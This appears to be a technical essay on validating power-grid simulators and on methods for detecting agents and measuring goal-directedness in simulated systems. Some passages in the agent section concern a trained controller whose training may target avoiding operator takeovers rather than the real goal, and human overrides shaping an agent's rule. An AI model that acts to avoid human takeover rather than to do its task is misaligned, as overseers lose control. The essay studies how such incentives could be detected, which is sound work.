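A simulator is faithful enough when its errors would not change the decision it informs. Suppose that a solar plant trips if the voltage at its substation stays above 440 kV for one second, and the grid company wants to know whether its reactor controller will prevent that. If the simulated voltage peaks at 428 kV and engineers know the simulator to be accurate within 5 kV, the company has its answer, and a more accurate simulator would only confirm it. If the simulated peak is 437 kV, the same simulator leaves the question open. Write $\hat q$ for the simulated value, $c$ for the limit and $e$ for the largest error the simulator can make. The simulation settles which side of the limit the real value falls on if

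$$|\hat q - c| > e.$$

$e$ is hard to find because engineers can measure a simulator's error only on past afternoons, and the company mostly cares about future ones.

### From the decision to the domain of validation

The company first writes down the decision it has to make, which here is whether to let the controller switch reactors on its own. It then lists the quantities that decision depends on: the voltage at each substation, how long the voltage stays above each relay's limit, and how much reactive power the nearby plants absorb.

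The next step is to set tolerances based on the decision the simulation will inform. The company might allow an error of 5 kV because its relays trip at least 5 kV above the voltages it expects the controller to hold. It should set this number before anyone compares a simulation with a recording, because people who have spent months on a simulation tend to think it matches. NASA requires its projects to record which decisions a simulation will inform and which results will count as acceptable.

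The engineers then verify the program, which NASA divides into two checks. Code verification tests whether the program does what its design specifies. An engineer can run a case with a known answer, such as the fall of 0.25 Hz per second that the swing equation gave for the loss of a 1 GW power station. Solution verification tests whether the numerical errors in a particular run are small enough. The engineer can halve the time step and run the same afternoon again. If the peak moves from 428 to 434 kV, the first figure came partly from the step size. Engineers who skip verification can miss a programming mistake because a wrong setting cancels it out, and the simulator then matches the recordings until conditions change.

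Engineers first compare each component model with tests of the device or recordings of its behaviour in past disturbances. They then check the model of the whole grid against a recorded event. To do this, they must first reproduce the grid's state just before the event, as NERC's *Power System Model Validation* (2010) explains. That state includes which lines were in service, how much power each station produced, how the transformers were set and how much power customers drew at each node. They then simulate the disturbance and compare the results with the recordings. Reconstructing the starting state can be most of the work. For the blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, it took thousands of hours and revealed that existing simulators underestimated the reactive power that customers drew.

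Both the component models and the simulation of the whole grid need to be checked. Every component model may be right even if the simulator lacks a control that links them, and the whole simulation may match a recording only because errors in two components offset each other.

When a simulation doesn't match a recording, engineers usually adjust uncertain settings until it does. This is called tuning or calibration. Matching that recording no longer tests the simulation, because the settings were chosen to produce the match. The company should therefore set some recorded events aside before tuning begins and look at them only after it ends.

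Finally, the company records the simulator's domain of validation, which in this case is the range of voltages, power flows, inverter output and seasons over which it stayed within tolerance. NASA lets engineers use a simulator outside its domain of validation, but they must state in a warning which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this might affect the results. Nearly every overvoltage cascade the grid company simulates would need such a warning.

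### What credibility standards require

NASA developed its standard partly in response to findings from the Columbia space shuttle accident investigation. The standard grades the evidence for validation from 0 to 4. At level 1, engineers have confirmed only that the simulator's concept suits the problem. Level 2 requires the simulator to match measurements from a similar system, and level 3 requires it to match the real system in a representative environment. At level 4, it must match the real system in its actual operating environment, across the system's whole range of operation. For levels 2 to 4, engineers may instead compare the simulator with a more detailed one that has already reached the same level.

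No level is compulsory, but engineers must report the level they reached and how far it falls short of the threshold their project chose, so that decision-makers can see how strong the evidence is. NASA also suggests rating how much the simulation influences the decision. The highest rating applies when there are no data from the real system or a similar one and no other simulation has been run. Simulations therefore tend to influence decisions most where they are hardest to validate. A draft handbook from NASA (2025) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

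V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for simulations of medical devices, addresses how much verification and validation a particular use needs. It leaves the methods to other documents. Its principle, according to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, is that a simulation's credibility should be proportional to how much people rely on it as evidence. A simulation that helps a designer choose between two prototypes needs less checking than one that replaces a clinical trial.

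The US Food and Drug Administration has extended this approach in its guidance. Pathmanathan (2024) points out in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* that V&V 40 implicitly assumes well-controlled bench tests, planned in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a heart valve but not for a national grid. Engineers can bench-test single grid devices but not the whole system, so for that they depend mostly on whatever disturbances happen to occur.

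NERC writes binding rules for North American grids, subject to approval by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) approved a new set, prompted by disturbances in which inverter-based plants cut their output or tripped. One of the new standards, MOD-033-3, applies to planning coordinators, the organisations that plan each part of the grid. At least once every 24 months, they must compare a steady-state simulation and a simulated disturbance with what happened on the real grid.

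The August 2025 draft of NERC's *Steady-State and Dynamic System Model Validation* (2025) does not specify how closely the simulator must match the real system. Planners write their own guidelines for deciding which differences are unacceptable and how to resolve them. This makes sense to the extent that the right tolerance depends on the decision, but a planner could choose tolerances so wide that every comparison passes. The standard goes back to an older FERC directive, cited in NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025), that requires engineers to simulate actual events and modify the simulator if it is not accurate enough. Modifying a simulator until it fits an event is tuning, so the planner still needs another event to test the result.

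A companion standard, MOD-026-2, covers component models. It has been mandatory since 1 April 2026, according to the equipment maker GE Vernova. It requires owners of larger inverter-based plants to supply EMT models of them, but exempts some older plants, including those whose manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six grid operators asked FERC to remove the exemption for unsupported plants, arguing that planners would lack the information they need to assess them. FERC kept it, partly because an owner building a new EMT model would have to stress the plant, which could endanger the grid. Planners can use a generic model instead, but it may lack the trip setting that matters.

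The term "model verification" can mislead in these rules because NERC defines it as checking a component model's structure and settings against the equipment's documents. A plant can pass that check even if the program that solves the equations has a bug, so someone must still verify the program in the engineering sense, by checking that it solves the equations correctly.

### How small errors build up

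Even a well-validated simulator is slightly wrong at each step, and a day has many steps. Let $P(\cdot\,|\,s)$ be the real probability distribution of the grid's next state when it is now in state $s$, with the controller in place, and let $\hat P(\cdot\,|\,s)$ be the simulator's version. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event $A$:

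$$\max_A \big|P(A\,|\,s) - \hat P(A\,|\,s)\big|.$$

Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. Now start the real grid and the simulator in the same state. A standard result in probability theory lets us pair their random draws so that both move to the same next state with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. If they do, the same argument applies to the following step. The chance that they stay together for all $T$ steps is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. As long as they stay together, either both fail or neither does, so the real failure probability $p$ and the simulated one $\hat p$ satisfy

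$$|p - \hat p| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the simulator's probability for any event in the next five minutes is off by at most 0.1 percentage points, but over the 288 five-minute steps in a day the bound grows to 0.25. Even if the simulated controller never failed, this bound would allow the real one to fail on one day in four, so it isn't useful to a company that wants fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 days.

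Reducing the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00000035, or one in 2.9 million. Even if every discrepancy were visible in the records, establishing this by the Rule of Three would take about 8.6 million steps without one, or 82 years of operation.

A better proof could not rule out an error this large, because some simulators are that far off. For example, a simulator might match the real grid perfectly except that it leaves out a faulty relay, which has a 0.001 chance of causing a blackout in any five-minute step. The simulated grid never fails, but over the 288 steps in a day the real one fails with probability $1 - 0.999^{288}$, or about 0.25.

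Other errors of the same size do no harm. A simulator could be wrong at every step about how a town divides its demand between heating and lighting, and its failure rate might not change at all. To tell the two cases apart, let $\hat V_t(s)$ be the simulated probability of a failure by the end of the day, starting from state $s$ at step $t$. If we replace the simulator with the real grid one step at a time and add up the changes, we get

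$$p - \hat p = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s'} \big(P(s'|s_t) - \hat P(s'|s_t)\big)\,\hat V_{t+1}(s')\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the states $s_t$ that the real grid visits. Each term is at most the simulator's error in state $s_t$ multiplied by the stakes there, meaning the gap between the highest and lowest values of $\hat V_{t+1}$ among the states that could come next.

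On an ordinary afternoon, a blackout is very unlikely whatever happens in the next five minutes, so the stakes are tiny, say one in a million. Suppose that once in 1,000 days the voltage comes so close to a relay's limit that the next step determines whether the grid recovers or blacks out, which puts the stakes at 1. If the simulator's error is 0.001 everywhere, the real and simulated failure rates differ by at most about 1.3 in a million per day, far below the general bound of 0.25.

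If the error rises to 0.2 only in the rare critical step, the average error per step goes up by less than a tenth of a percent, and a validation report based on averages would look the same as before. But the possible difference in failure rates rises to 2 in 10,000 per day, twice the rate the company wanted to rule out.

Accuracy near failures therefore matters much more than average accuracy, and the company should focus mostly on relay settings, trip delays and how plants behave at unusually high voltage. Even then, it can calculate the stakes only for events it knows about. In the example of the faulty relay, every ordinary step was critical, and nobody could have discovered that by studying the simulator.

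### The western North American blackout of 10 August 1996

In 1996, engineers in western North America learned how badly a simulator they used to set operating limits could perform near a failure. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) describe the outage and how they tried to reproduce it. They worked at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest.

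That afternoon, large amounts of power were flowing south from Canada and Washington to California, on alternating-current lines and on the Pacific HVDC Intertie, a 1,361 km direct-current link between Oregon and Los Angeles. At 15:42 a line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree, and current arced across. The line disconnected and its power shifted to other lines. Five minutes later the system lost two smaller lines, and thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric station began to trip because their protection malfunctioned.

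The power flow between north and south then began to swing about every four seconds. Automatic controls replaced the lost generation largely from stations further north, which put more load on the lines heading south. The swings grew, and at 15:48:52 the alternating-current lines to California disconnected and the grid broke into four islands. About 7.5 million customers lost power.

Kosterev and colleagues started a phasor simulation from the grid's state just before the final sequence of events and applied the same losses, using the standard data that utilities across the region had supplied. The simulated grid survived. Its oscillations died away, its voltages did not sag, and its frequency fell only 60% as far as the real frequency had. The simulated direct-current link carried constant power, whereas the power on the real link had oscillated along with the grid.

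This had immediate consequences because grid operators used such simulations to decide how much power the lines could safely carry. They cut the limit on the alternating-current route to California from 4,800 to 3,200 MW and the limit on the direct-current link from 3,100 to 2,000 MW. According to NERC, one of the main conditions for restoring the old limits was a successful validation study.

Kosterev and colleagues judged their simulations by four criteria, chosen to show whether a simulation reproduced the mechanism of the collapse. The north–south oscillation had to have the right frequency and damping, and both had to change as they did on the day. The direct-current link had to switch from constant power to swinging power. Voltages, power flows and grid frequency had to follow the right average course. Swings at different places on the grid had to have the right timing relative to one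 another. None of these criteria had a numerical tolerance.

The engineers made five changes to the simulator:

1. They replaced the component model of the direct-current link. The old one had two terminals and simplified controls, while the real link had four terminals and several layers of control. As voltages sagged, some of its converters reached their control limits during each downswing, which made the power on the link swing too.
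2. They added automatic generation control, the central system that raises output at selected power stations to restore frequency. Engineers usually left it out of simulations this short.
3. They stopped large steam power stations from raising their output as soon as frequency fell. Real boilers can take minutes to respond. With this change, the simulated fall in frequency matched the recording closely.
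4. They corrected the voltage controls of power stations on and near the lower Columbia River, which had supplied less reactive power than the standard data implied. Two plants were running at a fixed power factor, as Spanish wind and solar plants did in 2025, and at another an operator had intervened.
5. They changed how customers' demand responded to voltage. The standard data treated demand in the Northwest and Canada as drawing a constant current. It was a hot Saturday, so the engineers added motors to represent air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

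The new simulation reproduced the growing swings. Each cycle multiplies the size of a swing by about $e^{-2\pi\zeta}$, where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio, so the swings grow if $\zeta$ is negative.

| Stage | Recorded frequency | Simulated frequency | Recorded damping | Simulated damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz | 0.247 Hz | 0% | 0% |
| After automatic controls raised output | 0.242 Hz | 0.237 Hz | −2.66% | −2.62% |
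| Just before the grid broke up | 0.217 Hz | 0.208 Hz | −7.62% | −6.35% |

Kosterev and colleagues call the agreement very good, and it is for deciding whether the swings would grow or die away. The simulated growth rate in the last row is less accurate for estimating how much time an operator would have had, because a swing grows about 3.5-fold in 12 seconds at the recorded rate and about 2.7-fold at the simulated rate.

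Much of this was avoidable. In a comment printed with the study, John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote that a regional working group had reported nearly all of these problems some years earlier, with the direct-current link as a possible exception. The authors replied that the group's recommendations had been approved but not implemented.

### When several simulators fit the same record

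The 1996 study shows that the corrected simulator could reproduce one event after its builders had seen the recordings, which is weaker than showing that it could predict the next one. The engineers changed customers' demand in the simulator because the simulation still had too much damping after the first four changes, so the match in damping partly results from tuning.

Kip Morison, Solomon Yirga and Prabha Kundur of Powertech Labs also matched the oscillations, but they kept a simpler model of the direct-current link and left motors out of the simulation. They assumed that more of the demand drew constant power, so customers' equipment took more current when the voltage fell. With the standard data, they calculated a damping of 8.1%. With the new demand assumption and automatic generation control, damping was −3.2%, and the oscillations grew much as they had in reality.

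The two teams drew different lessons from their simulations. Morison and colleagues concluded that the grid would have become unstable even with much healthier voltages, and that adjusting stabilising controls at three power stations in southern California would have prevented the instability. In their simulation, adding a capacitor at one substation improved the damping only to −2.7%. Kosterev and colleagues concluded that capacitors at several places could have prevented the blackout. The teams did not simulate the same set of capacitors, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, both simulators reproduced the growing oscillations, and a grid company with money for one remedy would have chosen a different one depending on which simulator it relied on.

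A small example shows how this can happen. Let $\delta$ be the deviation of the angle between two groups of generators from its normal value. After a disturbance it roughly obeys

$$M\frac{d^2\delta}{dt^2} + D\frac{d\delta}{dt} + K\delta = 0,$$

where $M$ stands for inertia, $D$ for damping and $K$ for the strength of the lines that pull the groups back together. If we double all three, the equation has exactly the same solutions. However accurate the recording of a free oscillation is, it cannot distinguish the two grids. But suppose a power station now trips and the right-hand side becomes a sudden imbalance $\Delta P$. The initial acceleration is $\Delta P/M$, so the grid with the doubled settings responds half as strongly. An engineer who had tuned the simulator only to the oscillation could be wrong by a factor of two about the loss of a power station.

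In their reply to Morison and colleagues, Kosterev and colleagues warn that a good fit for one condition may not be a good fit for others. They also object that the constant-power demand was chosen to produce the oscillations, without regard to what customers were using. Their own changes have better support, because the direct-current link did have four terminals and the three hydroelectric stations were under automatic control that day. This evidence does not depend on how well the simulation fits, and it is a good reason to prefer their simulator. The evidence is weakest for the motors, since nobody had measured how many were running.

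Later events tested some of these changes. In May 2001, engineers switched off automatic generation control across the whole western grid and disconnected generation at the Grand Coulee and Hoover dams. NERC reports that many steam and gas power stations in the south did not respond to the resulting fall in frequency. This was evidence for the third change from outside the 1996 blackout.

The component model for motors was less accurate. Engineers adjusted motors' share of demand until the simulator matched the north–south oscillations of both August 1996 and August 2000. But with the same component model, the simulator wrongly showed voltage recovering instantly after some short circuits. In areas with many air conditioners, the voltage actually took more than two seconds to recover because the air conditioners' motors had stalled. Both earlier events were oscillations, so matching them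 had not tested whether motors would stall. Engineers in California and Florida eventually reproduced the slow recovery with a component model that switches from running to stalled when the voltage drops below about 60% of normal.

The simulation of a June 2004 disturbance is more worrying for the reactor controller. Three nuclear units at Palo Verde in Arizona tripped after a short circuit that lasted more than 30 seconds. The simulation reproduced the grid's frequency and main power flows reasonably well, so an engineer who checked only the frequency would have passed the simulator. But it overstated the reactive power from the Palo Verde generators by nearly 50% while the voltage was low.

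The best remedy is to validate the simulator on many events that differ in cause, season and operating conditions, and to judge it on events that were not used to tune it. NERC likewise recommends seeking the best match across a range of conditions instead of reproducing one response. Even this gives limited assurance, because by the Rule of Three, a simulator that matches all of 30 independent held-out events could still be wrong on up to 10% of similar ones. A planner who compares one disturbance every 24 months, the minimum under MOD-033-3, would need 60 years to collect 30 events. Smaller disturbances are more frequent and can speed this up, but they seldom push equipment to the limits at which it trips.

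The company can keep, say, 50 sets of simulator settings that match the recorded events within its tolerances, and test the reactor controller with each of them. If the voltage stays safely below 440 kV in all 50, the company does not need to know which set is right, although all of them may leave out the same thing. If the controller fails with six of the sets, the company can look for what those six have in common. For example, if all six assume an unusually low trip voltage at one solar plant, it can send someone to read the setting on the relay. Other questions will require limited trials on real equipment.

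## Finding which parts of a simulated system are agents

A grid company that tests a new tariff or alarm in a simulator needs to know which parts of the real grid are agents, because those parts may adapt to the change. An equipment list does not always identify them. For example, a supplier may deliver a battery controller as a sealed program without stating whether it keeps learning after installation.

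### A test by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition of an agent into a series of experiments. Their running example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability

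$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and going left wins it with probability 0.30. Now suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten. After enough trials the mouse will start going left, whereas a ball that happened to roll right would carry on rolling right.

The method separates two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables describe what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice $D$, the square $X$ where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese, $U$. Each has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. $\tilde X$ is the chance of slipping, $\tilde U$ is where the cheese usually lies, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's rule for choosing. Causal diagrams usually treat mechanisms as independent. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between them, and an agent's decision rule has arrows from the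 mechanisms that determine what its actions achieve.

To find the arrows, an experimenter takes two variables $W$ and $V$, holds all the others fixed, changes $W$ and watches $V$. The graph gets an arrow from $W$ to $V$ if, for some setting $y$ of the other variables and some pair of values $w$ and $w'$,

$$P(V \mid do(Y=y, W=w)) \neq P(V \mid do(Y=y, W=w')).$$

The symbol $do$ means that the experimenter sets a variable's value instead of waiting for it to occur. The procedure applies to both ordinary and mechanism variables.

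An arrow into the mouse's rule does not by itself show what the mouse is trying to get. The rule responds to both the ice and the position of the cheese, but it responds to the ice only because slipping can keep the mouse from the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore call an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ terminal if it passes two checks. The rule $\tilde V$ must still respond to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter cuts every effect of $W$ on later variables, and it must stop responding once the experimenter cuts every effect of $V$. The arrow from the ice fails the first check, because the mouse will not adapt to slipping if its position does not affect whether it gets the cheese.

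A second algorithm uses the graph to label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and as a utility if one points out of it. A utility is an objective that the decisions serve. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this gives the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
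2. Agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism.
3. An agent that has several equally good rules always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The fifth assumption is hopeless on a live grid, but Kenton and colleagues name software simulations as a setting where such experiments are cheap.

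### A battery and an inverter

An imaginary business has a battery, solar panels and a 230-volt supply. Each day, electricity costs 10p per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in one cheap hour and 40p in one expensive hour. The battery stores 10 kWh in one of these hours and releases it in the other, without losses. Its controller has two possible rules: charge in the cheap hour, which cuts the daily bill by £3, or charge in the expensive hour, which adds £3. During training, the controller tries both and keeps the one with the lower average bill. The solar inverter follows a fixed rule and absorbs 0.5 kilovars (kvar) of reactive power for each volt above 230.

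The ordinary variables here are the battery's output $D$, the meter reading $X$ and the bill $U$. We change the bill's mechanism so that each kWh the business draws lowers the bill by the posted price instead of raising it. We leave the posted prices unchanged, because swapping them would make even a fixed controller that reads prices charge the battery at a different hour, though its rule would be the same.

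Then we let the simulated business run and retrain the battery controller. Charging in the cheap hour now adds £3 a day to costs, so the controller learns to charge in the expensive hour. The inverter's rule is still half a kvar per volt.

For the inverter, the bill may be the wrong thing to reverse, because the inverter's reactive power acts on the voltage. Suppose the supply would sit at 240 volts without the inverter, and each kvar it absorbs lowers the voltage by half a volt. The inverter then settles at 4 kvar and 238 volts. If we reverse the effect, so that absorbing reactive power raises the voltage, it settles at about 6.7 kvar and 243.3 volts. It is still following its old rule, since $0.5 \times (243.3 - 230)$ is about 6.7, but the change in output alone could look like adaptation. The test must therefore compare rules, by plotting output against voltage in both runs and checking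 whether the line has moved.

Next we disconnect the battery from the meter, so that its output no longer affects the reading, and reverse the bill again. Both rules now cost the same, and the controller doesn't switch. Because the adaptation disappears when the output has no effect, the arrow from the bill to the controller's rule is terminal. This means the output is a decision and the bill is its utility.

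The rule would also change if we made the meter count the battery's output backwards, but with a flat daily fee, reversing the meter makes no difference to the rule. Training therefore aims at the bill, and the meter reading is only a means to it. The grid company could use the same comparison to learn about its reactor controller. Suppose the supplier keeps its training score secret, and the company suspects that the score depends only on how often operators take over. In the simulator, the company can make takeovers unrelated to the score and retrain. If the controller's rule no longer responds when someone changes how reactors affect the voltage, training was never aiming at the voltage itself.

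A careless experimenter can get both kinds of wrong answer. With the battery disconnected, the two rules tie, and a training program that breaks ties at random would pick different rules in half of all before-and-after comparisons. The third assumption excludes this in theory, but in practice engineers would have to repeat the training with many random seeds and compare how often the program picks each rule.

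Stopping too early causes the opposite mistake. The controller might score each rule by its average result over every day it has tried that rule, and try the two rules in constant proportions. After 300 ordinary days, it would then need 300 reversed days for the new evidence to balance the old. An engineer who stopped after 200 reversed days would record a learning controller as a fixed one. A simulator can run the extra days in moments, but the engineer has to know they are needed.

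### Why freezing the policy changes the answer

Suppose we copy the trained battery controller and switch off its training. Like any finished policy, the copy is not an agent, so the graph has no arrow into $\tilde D$. The arrow appears only if the system under test includes the training program.

| Change to the simulator | Inverter's rule | Battery rule after retraining | Frozen battery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
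| None | 0.5 kvar per volt above 230 | Charge in the cheap hour | Charge in the cheap hour |
| Bill reversed | Unchanged | Charge in the dear hour | Unchanged |
| Battery disconnected from the meter, then bill reversed | Unchanged | Unchanged, if ties always break the same way | Unchanged |

Software built on a language model can make this distinction unclear. The model's weights may stay the same for months while the software keeps a log of past bills and reads it before each decision. After two weeks of reversed bills, it might start charging in the expensive hour without any retraining. The rule has stayed the same if the experimenter treats the log as an input, but it has changed if "the rule" means what the controller does on an ordinary day once the log reflects the new bills. The second description is more useful to a grid company because the load on its lines has moved to another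 hour.

The level of detail an experimenter chooses can also change how many agents they find. Kenton and colleagues show this with actor-critic learning, a common design in which one program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts the reward each action will bring. Training pushes the actor to act on the critic's predictions and the critic to predict accurately, so the full diagram has two agents. Together they steer towards reward, and a coarser diagram that treats them as one system correctly shows a single agent that acts for reward. Someone who draws only the critic as an agent will miss the system's incentive to influence its surroundings, because the critic's utility is accuracy.

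In another case, a human may override the agent's actions. The procedure draws an arrow from the override mechanism to the agent's rule, because the best rule depends on when people step in. The same dependence exists when a grid company retrains its reactor controller with an operator alarm in place, even if no one has diagrammed it.

### Looking for boundaries in recorded data

For these experiments, someone must already have picked a controller to test. According to Foresight Institute's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, the aim of Gunnar Zarncke's project is to find agents in a complex system without assuming them in advance. Regulators could then detect agents without relying on what designers tell them.

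Zarncke starts from the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a thing from its surroundings. Let $z$ be the internal variables, $b$ the blanket and $s$ everything else. The blanket condition is

$$p(s, z \mid b) = p(s \mid b)\,p(z \mid b).$$

Once we know the state of the blanket, the surroundings give us no further information about the inside. For the battery controller, the inside would include its stored averages. The blanket would contain sensory variables, such as the posted price and the meter reading, and active variables, such as the battery's output. The weather and the neighbours' demand would be external.

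Real boundaries leak, and a controller that received no information from outside could not learn. Zarncke therefore allows a small tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$I(s; z \mid b) \le \varepsilon.$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one set of variables reduces our uncertainty about another.

The program takes a table of unlabelled readings over time and drops the variables that hardly change. It groups the rest into $N$ clusters, putting variables with high mutual information together, and tests whether each cluster has a blanket within the tolerance. If the test fails, it lowers $N$ and tries again. Finally, it labels each cluster's variables as sensory, active or internal, and treats all other variables as external.

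Zarncke tried the program on data from a simulation of simple controllers in a shared environment. It quickly merged controllers into a single agent if they interacted or drew on the same resource. It was likely to misclassify variables that seldom changed unless the recordings were very long. Several solar panels in different places all responded to the sun in the same way, and the program treated them as one agent.

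If each panel is on half the time, its state carries one bit of information. When all the panels switch together, one panel's state gives that whole bit for every other panel, so the clustering step has no basis for separating them. An experimenter using a simulator could separate them by shading one panel and observing that the others keep switching as before. They would also find that no panel is an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, because none would change its rule if its output had a different effect. A blanket only marks out a thing with inputs and outputs, such as a thermostat, so finding one doesn't show that the thing is an agent.

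These problems limit the method on a power grid, where every device interacts with its neighbours through voltage and frequency. Zarncke's controllers merged under the same condition. A protection relay may also sit unchanged for years, so the program would probably discard it at the first step, even though the Iberian blackout spread through relays. Zarncke does not claim that the program can find agents in real-world data yet, but it could still help draw up a list of candidates for experiments.

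Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, found no accepted way to identify entities even in the simple mathematical worlds he studied. He proposed looking for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable, a property that soap bubbles also have. His measure was infeasible to compute for large systems without significant approximations.

Fixed blankets also handle moving things badly. A flame travelling along a fuse remains the same flame while the material in it changes. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes a program that labels each element at each moment as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. An element's label can change over time, but it cannot pass between object and environment without going through the boundary. Many divisions usually satisfy these conditions,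 so the program selects the one that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

The researchers tested the new program on Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row and knocks one out at the far end. An older method with fixed Markov blankets always found a single object centred on the middle ball. The new program most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the stationary balls as the environment. On a simulated fuse, it usually picked out the flame but sometimes picked the burnt part behind it. In a simulated cell, it could label up to eleven objects and found five, counting the membrane as a new object after its shape changed.

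None of these objects needs to be an agent. The program might still suit a grid that is breaking apart, where the groups of generators that swing together can change within seconds. Beck and Ramstead warn that their version is not reliable for prediction, partly because it assumes linear dynamics and treats any departure from them as noise.

*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, chooses a scale by looking for the level of detail at which a system's present state has the most causal influence on its next state. It argues that, in systems under selection pressure, Markov blankets naturally form at that same level. On a power grid, this argument would apply better to competing companies and trained policies than to transformers, which engineers design one by one.

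### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton and colleagues' test in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score instead. The better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a utility function, the more goal-directed it is towards that function.

For a single choice, the prediction takes the form

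$$\pi_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta u(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta u(d')}},$$

where $u(d)$ is the utility of option $d$. The number $\beta$ is 0 for random choice, and a very large $\beta$ means that the better option nearly always wins. MacDermott and colleagues take the $\beta$ that best fits the observed behaviour and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness:

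$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(D) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of options. A battery controller that picks the cheaper of two rules on 80% of days scores

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19.$$

A system that always picks the cheaper rule gets the maximum score, $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If we treat each day as an independent choice, we can add the daily scores. A system that picks the cheaper rule 80% of the time scores about 5.8 over a month, so its behaviour typically favours the goal-directed explanation over random choice by about $e^{5.8}$, or more than 300 to one.

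The score depends only on behaviour, so it does not distinguish the learning controller from its frozen copy. Both get 0.69 under the ordinary bill. After the reversal, the learner switches rules and again gets 0.69. The frozen copy now picks the worse rule every day, but it also gets 0.69, because $\beta$ may be negative and a policy that always does the worst thing is as predictable as one that always does the best.

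MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives a negative score to anything that does worse than chance. Under this variant, the frozen copy's score would fall to −0.69 while the learner's stayed at 0.69. Scoring behaviour before and after a change of mechanism would therefore combine the two approaches, an extension they leave to future work.

Their experiments used CliffWorld, a board of 4 by 10 squares on which a program must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score for the true goal fell towards zero as the program's moves became more random, and it also fell when the task became easier. An optimal program scored 37.8 with one goal square but 16.8 with three, because more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. Similarly, almost any switching rule for the reactor keeps the voltage within limits on a mild afternoon, so a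 good record on such afternoons is poor evidence that the controller's training aims at a safe voltage.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. One of their objections is that the same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese in one maze may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Another objection is that several agents are hard to score together. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on the rule the other follows, and the computation needed to solve for both grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

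The point about fine distinctions is right, but it matters less to an engineer than to a philosopher. The grid company needs to know whether the battery controller will charge at a different hour under next year's tariff, and it can test that directly without identifying the controller's one true goal. The difficulty with several agents is more serious for a grid, because battery owners respond to prices that other owners have changed.

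Other studies examine a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model that finds its way across a "grid world", a maze made of squares. It compares the model's moves with optimal ones and probes its internal states. In principle, such probes could reveal a goal that does not show in the system's behaviour under ordinary conditions. They require access to the system's internals, which a supplier of proprietary software may refuse.

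### Who decides what counts as a mechanism

Kenton and colleagues' test works well once someone has sorted the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. Ryan Carey, commenting on their online summary, objected that a physical system does not come with its variables sorted. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. In a related criticism, MacDermott and colleagues show that one can draw essentially the same mouse example with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version with them.

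Everitt replied to Carey that repetition supplies the missing division between ordinary variables and mechanisms. Suppose the battery controller faces the same kind of choice every day and learns from earlier days. A change that applies on only one day alters an ordinary variable, and the controller cannot adapt to it in time, while a change that applies every day alters a mechanism. The controller's rule is the pattern in its choices once learning has settled. Everitt would treat the reflex like a thermostat, because its apparent purpose also comes from the process that made it, which for the reflex is evolution.

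This answer works well for a simulated battery, which can repeat the same day thousands of times, but less well for a rare event. No controller learns from repeated Iberian blackouts on the real grid, so the experimenter must decide whether training in a simulator counts as the repetition.

The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If we had left the bill out of the battery example, the procedure would have labelled the meter reading as the utility. An engineer might then have wrongly concluded that the controller would go on limiting the site's demand under a flat fee. The procedure makes another error when two agents have the same utility. It assigns all their decisions to one agent, so ten separately trained batteries with one common bill would count as a single agent.

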